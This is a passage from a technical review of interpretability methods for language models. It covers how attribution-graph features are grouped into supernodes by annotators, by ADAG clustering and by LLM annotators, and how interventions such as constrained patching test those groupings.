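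Experiments mostly agree with the diagram. Suppressing the features for a last digit of 6 weakens the whole last-digit route but leaves the estimate of the sum's size mostly intact. The model then answers 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should give 92, but the model answers 91, so this explanation of the wrong answers is at best approximate. The fixed weights between features suggest that the labels hold beyond this one problem. Features for "7 + 8" also promote numbers ending in 5, and the "\_6 + \_9" features connect to features for sums ending in 15 and 25.

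Most prompts don't allow this kind of check. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that, on ordinary language, their broad groups, such as "unknown entity" or "harmful request", combine features that have different roles at different depths. If experienced annotators can mistake an intermediate step for a result in simple addition, a coherent label on a group about refusals or geography is fairly weak evidence that its features have the same role.

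### The Dallas graph

The diagram of the Dallas prompt in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues) has boxes for the words "capital", "state" and "Dallas". The "Dallas" features, with some help from "state", activate a "Texas" supernode, and the "capital" features activate a "say a capital" supernode. Both supernodes raise the logit of "Austin", directly and through a third supernode, "say Austin". The shortcut from "Dallas" goes to "say Austin" without passing through "Texas".

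Grouping features by topic alone would make this diagram less informative. The "capital" and "say a capital" features share a subject, but the first group responds to a word in the prompt and the second prepares the model to name a city. If they were in a single box, the diagram would no longer show how the request for a capital becomes a tendency to answer with one. The Texas features can share a box because the differences between them don't matter for this question.

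The researchers tested the two routes by suppressing whole supernodes. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged.

The California features used in the swap that made the model answer "Sacramento" came from a second graph, built for the same question about Oakland. Its diagram matched the first, except that "California" replaced "Texas" and "say Sacramento" replaced "say Austin". Features for Georgia, from a prompt about Savannah, changed the answer to "Atlanta". The method also worked with British Columbia, China and the Byzantine Empire, for which the model answered "Constantinople". The researchers had to activate the features more strongly for some of the places that were not U.S. states, and they suggest that these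 features fit less naturally into the mechanism already active on the prompt.

This is good evidence that the model uses the information in the "Texas" supernode to choose a capital. If the supernode had only reflected that the text was about Texas, replacing it should not have produced the correct capital of another place. But the experiment replaces all the features together, so one or two strong features might account for most of the effect. The result is therefore better evidence that the model has a Texas step than that the supernode's exact list of features is right.

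### Edges between supernodes

A supernode diagram also needs arrows between its boxes. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the weight of an arrow from a source supernode $S$ to a target supernode $T$ as

$$E_{S \to T} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} x_t\, I_t}{\sum_{t \in T} x_t}, \qquad I_t = \sum_{s \in S} A'_{ts}$$

Here $A'_{ts}$ is the share of target node $t$'s input that comes from source node $s$, so $I_t$ is the share that comes from the whole source supernode. The factor $x_t$, which the researchers call $\text{frac\_external}$, is the share of $t$'s input that comes from outside its own supernode. The arrow's strength is therefore a weighted average of how much the target supernode's members depend on the source supernode, and members that get most of their input from their own supernode count for less.

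Suppose the target supernode has two members. Node $t_1$ takes 0.6 of its input from the source group and none from its own group, so its $\text{frac\_external}$ is 1. Node $t_2$ takes 0.3 from the source group and 0.5 from $t_1$, so its $\text{frac\_external}$ is 0.5. The weight of the arrow is

$$\frac{1.0 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.3}{1.0 + 0.5} = \frac{0.75}{1.5} = 0.5.$$

A plain average would give 0.45. The difference is much larger for a chain of similar features. If "Texas" contained five features in successive layers, the first might get all its input from "Dallas" and each of the others might get all its input from the one before. A plain average would then give the arrow from "Dallas" a weight of only 0.2, because four of the five features receive nothing from "Dallas" directly. The weighted formula gives 1, because only the first feature gets input from outside the group. With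 the weighted formula, the arrow therefore doesn't look weaker when the model repeats a signal over several layers.

The arrow depends on the annotator's choices as well as on the model. If the annotator put $t_1$ and $t_2$ in separate boxes, the diagram would have arrows of 0.6 and 0.3 from the source and one of 0.5 from $t_1$ to $t_2$, though the underlying edges would be the same. A single box is easier to read, but it hides that $t_2$ depends partly on $t_1$.

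### Objections to manual grouping

Ameisen and colleagues call the process "inherently somewhat subjective" and supernodes a "not-very-principled abstraction". Two careful annotators could disagree about whether the layer 9 feature belongs in "Digital" or how many features make up "say \_A". Their diagrams would have different arrows, and suppressing groups with the same name could have different effects. The researchers tried automatic clustering, but no method covered the range of groupings they needed.

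Manual grouping is also slow. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a cycle in which researchers inspect many activations, group features by intuition and revise the groups by trial and error. At two hours per prompt, an estimate from a Neuronpedia podcast, 100 prompts would take 200 hours. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* (2026) also treats manual grouping as time-intensive and proposes to automate it. As long as people do the grouping, most claims will be based on a few chosen examples, which makes it hard to know how often a mechanism occurs.

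More examples would not solve the problem of comparing them, because two supernodes with the same name can share few features, as with the "say during" features. An annotator who already expects a Texas step may also give that name to a looser set of features on the second prompt, making the two diagrams look more alike than the underlying graphs are. *Applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution* compares graphs without naming any groups. It counts small wiring patterns, such as a feature that affects a second one both directly and through a third, and finds a common structure across all the types of task it examines. These counts don't depend on an annotator's labels, but they don't show whether two prompts both involve Texas.

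Ameisen and colleagues omit the edges inside each box from their diagrams. They often also omit features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as those that indicate that the prompt is a maths problem. For this reason, they don't measure whether the diagram alone is sufficient to explain the answer. They also don't score supernodes for coherence, so readers have to judge from the published features whether the groups make sense. Readers can do this for one graph, but it is impractical for comparing annotators or testing whether a new method groups features better.

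The researchers mainly reply that they use the graphs to generate hypotheses, which they then test by changing features in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues take the same view in their comparison of dictionaries. A supernode can be useful in this way without being the only correct grouping, as long as it leads to a specific prediction, such as that replacing the Texas features with California features will change the answer to "Sacramento". Ameisen and colleagues also find that even imperfect labels reveal a good deal of structure.

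This is a fair defence of supernodes as a research tool, and it answers much of the worry about subjectivity when the claim is that a particular step exists. It supports the groups' exact boundaries less well. If the "Texas" supernode contained two features that matter and five that do nothing, suppressing all seven could give the predicted result just as well as suppressing the two that matter.

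## Grouping by algorithm and by language model

Annotators need an hour or more to group the nodes of one graph and may disagree about the result, so several research teams have tried to automate the work. A program needs a measure of how similar two nodes are. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their decoder vectors (the directions they write) and by the graph's adjacency matrix (the list of all its edges), but neither method was sufficient. A useful measure has to capture what features do on the prompt, because a supernode like "Michael Jordan" can include features with otherwise unrelated meanings.

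Two systems from 2026 use other information to form groups. ADAG compares units by the tokens that drive them and the answers they promote, then groups them with a clustering algorithm. The other system gives a language model short descriptions of the features and asks it to sort them into groups.

### Attribution profiles

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group MLP neurons, mostly from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the same kind of unit as in their earlier study of the Dallas prompt. They build an attribution graph of neurons and compute two lists of numbers for each neuron on each prompt. The neuron's input attribution is the part of its activation that comes from each token, and its output contribution is the amount it adds to the logit of each candidate answer:

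$$\text{Attr}_i = \mathbf{x}_i \cdot \frac{\partial a}{\partial \mathbf{x}_i}, \qquad \text{Contrib}_j = a\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the neuron's activation, $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, and $z_j$ is the logit of candidate $j$. If a neuron has an activation of 4 and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the logit of "Austin", its contribution to "Austin" is 2. As in other attribution graphs, the researchers freeze the nonlinear steps, so these numbers include every path through the model. The two lists together form the neuron's attribution profile.

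Annotators usually describe a unit using the passages that activate it most and the tokens it promotes. Arora and colleagues object that this evidence describes the unit only at the token where it fires. In a sample of 128 neurons per layer, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. The layer 0 neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token position more than half of the time. An attribution profile includes these distant causes and effects.

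To compare two neurons on a prompt, the researchers take the cosine similarity $u$ of their input attributions and the cosine similarity $v$ of their output contributions. They replace negative values with zero and combine the two with a harmonic mean:

$$s = \frac{2uv}{u + v}$$

The following constructed example compares neuron A with three others. All three respond to nearly the same tokens as A, but B promotes similar answers, C promotes mostly different ones, and D suppresses the answers that A promotes. As an alternative, the researchers also tested the rescaled mean, which puts the ordinary average of $u$ and $v$ on a scale from 0 to 1.

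| Pair | Input similarity | Output similarity | Rescaled mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| A and C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| A and D | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.53 | 0 |

With the rescaled mean, A and D still look moderately similar, although a cluster containing both would partly cancel itself out. The harmonic mean is high only when both similarities are high, and it is zero for the opposed pair.

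The final score for a pair is the average over all prompts on which both neurons survive pruning. A pair that survives together on only one prompt, and matches there, can therefore score as high as a pair that matches on 50. Because the score combines many prompts, the members of an ADAG cluster play similar roles across a set of related prompts. This also places ADAG's clusters somewhere between families and supernodes.

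Attribution profiles also record only the two ends of the computation, so they can miss the order of the steps between them. Suppose a Dallas neuron affects the output only by exciting a Texas neuron, which has no other input. Both neurons then get all their activation from the token "Dallas". If the Texas neuron adds 3 to the logit of "Austin" and 1 to that of "Texas", so does the Dallas neuron, because its whole effect passes through the Texas neuron. Both cosines are 1, so the algorithm would tend to merge the two neurons even though they are successive steps. The edge between them would reveal the order, but the similarity score doesn't use it.

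### From similarities to clusters

ADAG turns the table of similarities into groups by spectral clustering. If $A_{ij}$ is the similarity of neurons $i$ and $j$, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each neuron's total similarity to all neurons, the method uses the normalised Laplacian

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} A\, D^{-1/2}.$$

The eigenvectors of $L$ with the $k$ smallest eigenvalues give every neuron $k$ coordinates, and strongly linked neurons tend to be close together. A standard algorithm, k-means, then divides the neurons into $k$ clusters. The researchers choose $k$ by hand, using 64 for questions about state capitals and 256 for addition.

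Arora and colleagues want clusters that are cohesive, not too unequal in size, and free of neurons with opposed effects. They compared several methods on the capitals questions. With 64 clusters, some of the results were:

| Similarity and clustering method | Variation in size | Silhouette | Opposed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, normalised | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Rescaled mean, normalised | 0.54 | 0.04 | 1.5% |
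| Plain mean without negatives, normalised | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| Plain mean without negatives, unnormalised | 2.04 | 0.27 | 5.2% |
| Harmonic mean, unnormalised | 3.05 | 0.20 | 11.7% |
| K-means on the joined profiles | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |

Variation in size is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean. A value of 4.16 means that a few huge clusters hold most of the neurons. An opposed pair is two neurons in one cluster whose contributions have opposite signs for every candidate answer. Two neurons with opposite signs for "Austin" but the same sign for some unlikely candidate would not count. The fifth row shows that a similarity of zero doesn't guarantee separation, since two opposed neurons can still end up in the same oversized cluster.

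The silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1, compares a neuron's average distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster. The chosen method scores 0.19, which means roughly that a typical neuron is only 19% closer to its own cluster than to the next one. With 16 clusters, the score is 0.07. Both scores are low, particularly since the researchers compute them from the same profiles that produced the clusters. The method is clearly better than k-means on the joined profiles, but the neurons don't seem to form sharply separate groups, and a different number of clusters would move many of the boundaries.

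ADAG also describes each cluster in words. One language model proposes descriptions of the inputs that activate the cluster and the outputs it promotes, and another predicts the cluster's values from each description. A description's score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. For eight groups that people had made by hand in the Dallas circuit, the automatic descriptions scored about the same as an expert's on inputs (0.77 versus 0.78) and better on outputs (0.81 versus 0.65). But the system had an advantage, because it made 20 attempts for each group and kept the one that did best on this same score.

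### What happens when a cluster is removed

Llama answers the Dallas question with "Austin" 96.5% of the time. When Arora and colleagues set the "Dallas Texas" cluster to zero, this fell to 52.7%, and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Zeroing a cluster for the first token of capital cities made the model answer "Texas" with 93.4% probability. Neuronpedia had got the same answer by steering down the "capital" features. In Qwen3 32B, zeroing the cluster "Austin Dallas capital" reduced "Austin" from nearly 100% to 2.6%.

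The name "Dallas Texas" suggests that the algorithm merged two steps that human annotators had kept separate. The ablation therefore shows that the cluster matters, but it doesn't show that the model goes from Dallas to Texas.

Most of the clusters in this graph have little effect on the answer. The paper lists results for 25 of them on the Dallas question. For 21 of these, including clusters named after places in Iowa, Hawaii and Nevada, zeroing the cluster left the probability of "Austin" between 94% and 97%. Other questions gave less clear results. On the one with the answer "Sacramento", zeroing the "Los Angeles California" cluster lowered the probability of the answer only to 89%, compared with around 93–94% for most clusters. Zeroing a cluster with the vaguer name "state name bias" lowered it further, to 74%. The names are also inconsistent, as another table in the paper calls the Los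 Angeles cluster "state tokens".

In a case study of harmful medical advice, changing a single cluster raised the share of unsafe answers from 28% to about 90% in some cases and reduced it to zero in others.

ADAG found clusters for addition that are easy to interpret but have little effect on the answer. Arora and colleagues traced all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A cluster called "sums near 42" is active mainly when the sum is near 40 or 140, and another is active when the sum is even. For 18 + 24, they tested setting each of nearly 60 clusters to zero and, separately, doubling it. The model's top answer was 42 every time, with a probability of at least 70%.

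The clusters may still be meaningful. Zeroing one for even sums raised the combined probability of the wrong answers 41 and 43 from almost zero to about 4%. We would expect these mistakes from a model that had lost some information about whether the sum is even. The effect may be small because the model has several ways to reach the right answer and can do without any one of them. Dividing the neurons into 256 clusters may also have split up parts that work together.

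### A language model as annotator

Patel, Zhang and Hu use a simpler method in *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*. They build graphs for Gemma 2 2B with per-layer transcoder features and have GPT-5 mini write a short description of each feature, based on five passages that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. GPT-5 mini then sorts the descriptions into supernodes in three passes.

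In the first pass, GPT-5 mini reads the descriptions of the 50 features with the most influence, along with the prompt and Gemma's three most likely answers. It proposes and names groups, and leaves out features that seem irrelevant. Next, it receives the remaining features in batches of 50 and assigns them to the existing groups, rarely creating a new one. In the last pass, it reviews all the groups, merges equivalent ones, moves misplaced features and drops groups that don't help explain the answer.

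The instructions contain much of what human annotators had learned. A feature for Texas, a feature that makes the model say "Texas", and a feature that suppresses the word must go in separate groups. Features for grammar and punctuation usually stay ungrouped. How fine the groups should be depends on the prompt. On the Dallas prompt, for example, the neighbouring southern states might share a group while Texas keeps its own.

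The cost rises with the size of the graph, from about 3–6 cents for around 80 features to 61 cents for around 585.

This makes it possible to search for interesting graphs without choosing the prompts by hand. The researchers annotated the graphs of 1,000 unfinished Wikipedia passages, had GPT-5.4 rate them, and read the ten most promising. In one of the two they highlight, the passage describes a highway that follows "the North", and Gemma predicts "Fork". The text never mentions water, but groups about rivers are active. Gemma then continues with "of the Flathead River", so it may already have been preparing to name a river. In the other graph, about an Academy Award, separate groups for animation, documentaries and other films are active at once, as if several possible answers were competing.

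### What the detection scores measure

Patel and colleagues compared the automatic groups with human ones on 15 graphs that people had already annotated. They had a language model describe every group and then ran two tests. In the feature test, a model gets a group's description and ten features, and has to pick the feature that belongs to the group. In the text test, it gets ten passages and has to pick the five that activate features in the group.

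| Grouping | Features per group | Feature test | Text test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Language model, top 50 features | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Language model, top 100 features | 7.1 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Language model, all features | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | – | 10% | 50% |

Groups made by people and groups made by a language model both do far better than random groups. The two kinds score almost the same on the text test, with people's groups slightly ahead (72.0% to 70.9%) when Claude Haiku 4.5 is the judge. The language model's groups seem to do much better on the feature test, but that comparison isn't entirely fair.

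The nine wrong choices come from features that the annotator left ungrouped. People grouped an average of only 34 of the roughly 585 features in a graph, and the 550 or so left over probably included many that would fit the description. If an annotator grouped five Texas features and left out a sixth, the sixth could appear as a wrong choice. The language model, given all the features, leaves out mainly those it classifies as irrelevant, so its wrong choices should be easier to reject. This could also explain why its score rises from around 82% for the top 200 features to 93% for all of them.

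The test also favours groups based on descriptions, because it uses descriptions to judge them. For example, the odd description of the Old West feature would count against the "Michael Jordan" supernode, even though the feature belongs there because of its effect.

Groups can score well while revealing little about a mechanism, and addition is the clearest example. The researchers applied the same procedure to about 200 addition problems and had a language model classify the names of the 1,885 resulting groups. Only 12 names referred to a step in the arithmetic. Most referred to digits or symbols in the prompt, and most of the rest to the kind of number the model might output next. In the two graphs they show, no group was related to carrying or to the size of the sum. Yet in a sample of 20 graphs, the groups scored 87% on the feature test and 70% on the text test.

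Gemma 2 2B may lack some of the structure that other researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the two graphs shown, for instance, it predicts only the first digit of the answer. But GPT-5 mini would probably have missed the structure even if it was there. It had only five passages for each feature, and even experienced annotators mislabeled addition features when they had only passages.

The system did much better on questions like the Dallas one. The researchers wrote 100 of them, half about U.S. states and half about other countries, and checked whether the system formed a group named after the intermediate state or country. It did for 97. In two of the other three, the graph contained suitable features but the system didn't group them, and in the third, the graph contained no suitable features.

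However, GPT-5 mini has probably learned that Dallas is in Texas, and it is given both the prompt and the likely answers. It could therefore predict a "Texas" group without reading any descriptions. It is instructed to take names from the descriptions, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) raises similar questions about a related experiment, in which Claude Opus 4.1 described attention heads and MLP layers in published circuits and then clustered them by those descriptions. The results often resembled the human explanations, but Claude showed signs of having memorised at least one of the circuits and could infer some of the others from superficial clues.

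Steering provides better evidence for the middle step. Doubling the activations of the state or country group raised the probability of the correct answer, and setting them to zero lowered it, whether or not Gemma had originally answered correctly. The increase is especially useful evidence because damaging almost any important part of a model can make a correct answer less likely, but few arbitrary changes would make it more likely. These groups seem to carry information that Gemma uses, even if their names partly reflect information GPT-5 mini already had.

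The method's main weakness is that it leaves out much of the graph. GPT-5 mini isn't given a feature's layer, token position or edges. If two features have similar descriptions, it can easily group them even when they affect different parts of the computation, like the two features for green in Claude. *Circuit Oracle*, by Tan, Kabir and colleagues, uses the edges more directly. Its system of language model agents answers questions about a model by following paths through the graph, for example to find out whether a prediction depends on irrelevant features.

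Agents could also run experiments to check their own explanations, but so far they do this unreliably. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested agents on 84 small circuits with known algorithms. The units were again attention heads and MLP layers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right role from a list of five for 79% of the 163 components. Always choosing the most common role would have been right for 44%. The stronger models usually started with reasonable hypotheses but failed more often when testing them, because their plans were incomplete or their code didn't run. Only 52% of GPT-5.4's attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

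There is still no common test for comparing grouping methods. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features based on their responses to related prompts. It uses random groups for comparison because the field has no standard clustering method. ADAG's silhouette scores can't be compared with the detection scores above because they measure different things on different models.

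### Neurons or transcoder features

Patel and colleagues also applied their method to Gemma's raw MLP neurons, using ADAG's code to build the graphs. They collected the passages for each neuron themselves, from the same kind of text as the passages for the transcoder features. Because a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, they described the two cases separately.

| Unit | Units per graph | Grouped per graph | Share grouped |
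|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 148.1 | 32.1 | 21.6% |
| Transcoder features | 44.6 | 26.8 | 60.2% |

These are averages over the 100 questions about capitals. The researchers suggest that many neurons don't stand for a clear concept. Part of the gap may come from the size of the graphs, since the researchers deliberately kept more neurons to get a similar number into groups. Going further down a ranking usually adds less important units, which would lower the share for transcoder features too. Slightly more neurons than transcoder features end up in groups.

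Still, the neuron graphs are missing some useful groups. For a question about the capital of the state containing Burlington, the neuron graph lacks the "Vermont" group found in the transcoder graph. For one about Wilmington, it lacks groups for Philadelphia and New Jersey.

Neurons may still be good units for supernodes. Arora and colleagues had found groups of Llama neurons by hand for both steps of the Dallas question, and the ADAG clusters affect the answer as expected. The difference could come from the model, but the methods also use different evidence. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is hard to describe from its top passages, so a method that relies on descriptions will often leave it out. An attribution profile can still show what the neuron does on the prompts under study. Transcoder features are probably the better choice for grouping by description, but their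 advantage for grouping by effect is much less clear.

### Neuron groups that recur across prompts

Both systems start from prompts that researchers selected, or from one prompt at a time. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) look for groups of neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses repeatedly on ordinary text. Their method resembles the search for feature families, but it counts how often neurons matter together instead of how often they fire together.

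The researchers score every neuron at the last token position of ten million prompts, using the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the predicted token's log probability. For each prompt, they list the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer, then link neurons that appear in these lists together more often than chance predicts. If two neurons each appear on 1% of prompts, they would appear together on about 1,000 prompts by chance, and the researchers would link them only if they did so on at least roughly 1,250. The Leiden algorithm then groups the linked neurons into communities, which the researchers limit to 128 neurons each.

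A community then has to pass three tests on new prompts, all within a chosen set of layers. Setting its neurons to zero must change the model's prediction substantially. Keeping them while removing nearly all other MLP neurons in those layers must leave the prediction almost unchanged. The researchers always keep a few neurons that are important on more than 20% of prompts. Removing the community along with the others must change the prediction, because otherwise a community could pass the second test just because those layers hardly affect the prediction.

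One community has six neurons, one in each of six layers, and promotes words that start with a vowel when the previous word is "an". The researchers measured changes in the prediction by KL divergence, which is 0 for identical probability distributions. Removing the six neurons gave a median of 4.99 on random prompts ending in "an". Keeping only these six and four of the always-important neurons, out of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, gave a median of 0.053.

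At least one community passed all three tests on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with about 3% after the researchers shuffled the communities' members within each layer. Passing means only that the community accounts for the contribution of at least one layer. The pass rate is 3.3% if the community must account for 12 or more layers.

Being strongly active together was a poor guide to which neurons worked together in a smaller run by Shilov and colleagues. Communities based on activation times gradient covered 9.9% of prompts, but those built from neurons chosen by activation alone covered only 2.5–2.7%. That was slightly less than the 2.9% for shuffled communities, which had some advantage because they still contained neurons selected using activation times gradient. The run used neurons, and the activity of transcoder features might be more informative.

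The "an" community also shows why it is hard to say exactly which members a group needs. On prompts where the community passed the tests, removing any single neuron had almost no effect, while removing all six raised the divergence to 4.56. The strongest neuron could produce much of the group's effect alone, but two of the others together could replace it. In a community that copies names from earlier in the text, by contrast, removing one key neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Testing each member separately would therefore identify the key neuron in the second community but wrongly dismiss all six in the first.

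So far, the method mostly finds simple behaviour. A language model classified 5,281 of the communities, labelling 42% as completing common phrases such as "each other" and under 4% as retrieving facts or computing something. The method also looks only at the last token position, so on the Dallas prompt it could find neurons at "is" that help produce "Austin" but would miss any at "Dallas" that identify the state.

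## Testing a supernode by intervention

Calling a set of features the "Texas" supernode can mean four things, each a stronger claim than the last. The first is that the features have similar meanings. The second is that they act together on the output, so changing all of them changes the answer predictably. The third is that they act along the edges of the graph, for example by exciting "say Austin", which then raises the logit of "Austin". The fourth is that the original model, not just the replacement model, computes the answer in these steps.

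Descriptions are enough to show that features have similar meanings, and the detection scores in *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* are evidence of this kind. To show that features act together, researchers have to change the whole group and compare the effect with that of changing another group. To test the edges, they also have to measure the intermediate groups, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they suppressed "Dallas". The claim about the original model needs the most evidence, because the graph would have to predict the effects of many interventions and the size of those effects, including for interventions that researchers did not expect to work.

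The addition experiments in Claude 3.5 Haiku are a good example of evidence about edges. Suppressing last-digit features mainly weakened the last-digit route. Ameisen and colleagues also found that suppressing the features for a number's approximate size weakened the estimate of the sum's size but did not affect the last-digit route. Two separate routes explain both effects, neither of which would result from general damage to the model's arithmetic.

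### Changing a cross-layer feature

Cross-layer transcoder (CLT) features are awkward to change because each one writes to several layers. Adding the change at every layer as the model runs can count the feature twice.

Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes 1 unit to the MLP output of layer 2 and 1 unit to that of layer 3. In the original model, layer 3 writes its unit only because it reads the unit from layer 2. If a researcher subtracts 1 unit at layer 2, layer 3 also writes 1 unit less as a result. Subtracting another unit at layer 3 brings the total removed to 3, although the feature contributed only 2.

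Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They first run the model unchanged and record its MLP outputs. Then they choose a range of layers and calculate a new output for each layer $\ell$ in the range:

$$\mathbf{y}'^{\,\ell} = \mathbf{y}^{\ell} + (\alpha - 1)\,a_s\,\mathbf{d}_s^{\ell}$$

Here $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$ is the recorded output, $a_s$ is the feature's activation, $\mathbf{d}_s^{\ell}$ is the direction it writes at layer $\ell$, and $\alpha$ is the steering factor. The final step is to run the model again while holding the MLP outputs in the range at these values. In the example, ablating the feature over layers 2 and 3 removes exactly 2 units, because layer 3 can no longer respond to the change at layer 2. The MLPs after the range run normally, so they can still respond. Attention patterns stay fixed, as they do in the graph.

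A range that ends too early misses what the feature writes to later layers, and one that ends too late blocks the steps the researchers want to observe. On the acronym prompt, the "Analytics" features affect the answer mostly through "say \_A", "say DA\_" and "say DAG", which are in layers 13 and later. The effect of suppressing "Analytics" should therefore level off before layer 13 and shrink if the range extends further. If the range included every layer, the researchers would fix every MLP output in advance and learn nothing about how the MLPs respond.

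Iterative patching lets features inside the range respond to the intervention. After changing a feature, the researchers recompute the next layer's features, use them to compute that layer's output, and continue to the end of the range. They then insert the resulting residual stream into the original model. This includes the knock-on effects that constrained patching blocks, but the transcoder determines those effects inside the range. Repeated encoding and decoding also lets errors build up. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing a graph because it makes a more precise change.

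### Direct effects are nearly certain to agree

A successful constrained patch can be weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a graph has an edge from feature A to feature B. The edge is computed by multiplying what A writes by the direction that B reads, with attention held fixed. Suppressing A under the same conditions changes B's input by almost the same calculation. If the patch's layer range ends at the layer where B reads, the result is guaranteed to agree with the edge.

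The effects after B are therefore the informative part of the experiment, because the change in B has to pass through the original model's own MLPs before it affects C and the output, and the transcoder may have described those MLPs wrongly. Ameisen and colleagues make this point, and it applies to their diagrams too. On the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" has a direct edge to "say Austin" as well as a path through "Texas". If "say Austin" becomes less active when researchers suppress "Dallas", some of that drop comes from the direct edge and does not test the Texas step.

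Ameisen and colleagues tested many such effects by ablating every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. For each feature, they patched from its own layer to two layers later and recorded how much the later features changed. The graph's influence scores and the measured changes had an average rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean the rankings matched perfectly. The scores therefore account for about half of the variation in rank.

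A score of 0.72 is fairly good for a method that doesn't use the ablations. But the comparison includes direct effects, which are nearly certain to agree, so the score probably overstates how well the graph predicts indirect effects. The comparison also uses absolute values, so a graph could score well even if it often swapped excitation and inhibition.

A separate experiment compared the original 18-layer research model with its local replacement model. The researchers made matching changes in both, subtracted each model's activations without the change, and compared the two differences at every later layer. One layer after the change, the differences had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalised squared error of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so at that layer the change in the replacement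 model seems to be about the right size but partly in the wrong direction.

Agreement gets worse as the change passes through more layers. The direction of the change drifts gradually, but its size can become very wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect that normalisation is partly responsible for the errors in size. Graphs built with per-layer transcoders have much the same problem. Supernode diagrams often connect early features for a word in the prompt to late features for the answer, so many of the most interesting claims based on them involve effects across many layers, where the replacement model is least reliable.

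### Strong pushes and chosen layers

The case studies mostly matched the graphs' predictions, which is hard to reconcile with these measurements. One possible reason is that the case studies use a less demanding test. Ameisen and colleagues usually change a whole supernode and check whether the activity of other groups goes up or down, and they describe this degree of validation as very coarse.

Their interventions are also large. If a feature has an activation of 4, ablation lowers it by 4, a factor of −1 lowers it by 8, and the factor of −5 they needed for "say \_A" lowers it by 24. When they switch on features that are inactive on a prompt, they often set them well above their usual activation. The features may capture only part of the mechanism, as they suspect, but a change six times as large as a feature's own contribution can take the model into a state it never reaches on ordinary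 text. The answer might then change for reasons unrelated to the graph.

The researchers also end each supernode's range at whichever layer reduces the answer's logit the most, which could make an irrelevant group look important. They have to choose a range somehow, because an unsuitable one would hide a real effect, but the largest of many results tends to be large even by chance. If an irrelevant group had a 10% chance of producing a noticeable drop at each of 17 layers, and the layers were independent, it would produce at least one such drop 83% of the time. The real figure would be lower, since neighbouring layers give similar results.

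Both doubts apply more to some experiments than to others. A strong push at a convenient layer could easily make a model stop outputting "Austin", but it is much less likely to make the model output "Sacramento". A control group given the same push and the same search over settings would measure the difference in likelihood.

### How probe prompting forms groups

Birardi and Paulo used control groups of this kind in the 2026 revision of *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*. The 2025 version relied on correlations and left interventions for future work. The revision tests groups of CLT features in Gemma 2 2B, with about 45,000 interventions according to the abstract of *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*.

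The method starts from one attribution graph and by default keeps the smallest set of features that accounts for 95% of the total influence, typically 200 to 700 features. A language model then proposes the concepts involved in the prompt, and each concept becomes a probe, a short sentence that presents the concept in a different context. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Wilmington, the probes include a statement that Dover is the capital of Delaware, a sentence giving Wilmington as an example of a major city there, and a description of what a capital city is, without naming a place.

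The researchers run the model on every probe and summarise each feature's response in an activation signature. The signature includes the token on which the feature peaks, how often it peaks on the same token, and whether its peaks fall on content words or on function words such as "is" and "of". It also measures how concentrated the activation is:

$$\text{sparsity} = \frac{a_{\max} - a_{\text{mean}}}{a_{\max}}$$

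A feature with an activation of 10 on one of five tokens and 0 on the others has a mean of 2 and a sparsity of 0.8. If the activations were 10, 8, 8, 7 and 7 instead, the mean would be 8 and the sparsity 0.2.

Fixed rules then give each feature one of four roles:

| Role | Typical behaviour on the probes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Peaks on the same word nearly every time | A layer 0 feature for "iPhone" |
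| Concept | Peaks on several related words | A layer 4 feature for "Edward", "Hopper" and "Nighthawks" |
| Relationship | Is active across much of the sentence | A layer 7 feature for capitals, states and cities |
| Say-X | Peaks on function words, in layer 7 or later | A layer 11 feature active just before a founder's name |

The program names each dictionary or concept feature after the word on which it activates most strongly. To name a say-X feature, it looks for the nearest content word within seven tokens, searching forwards from "is" and backwards from "of". Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

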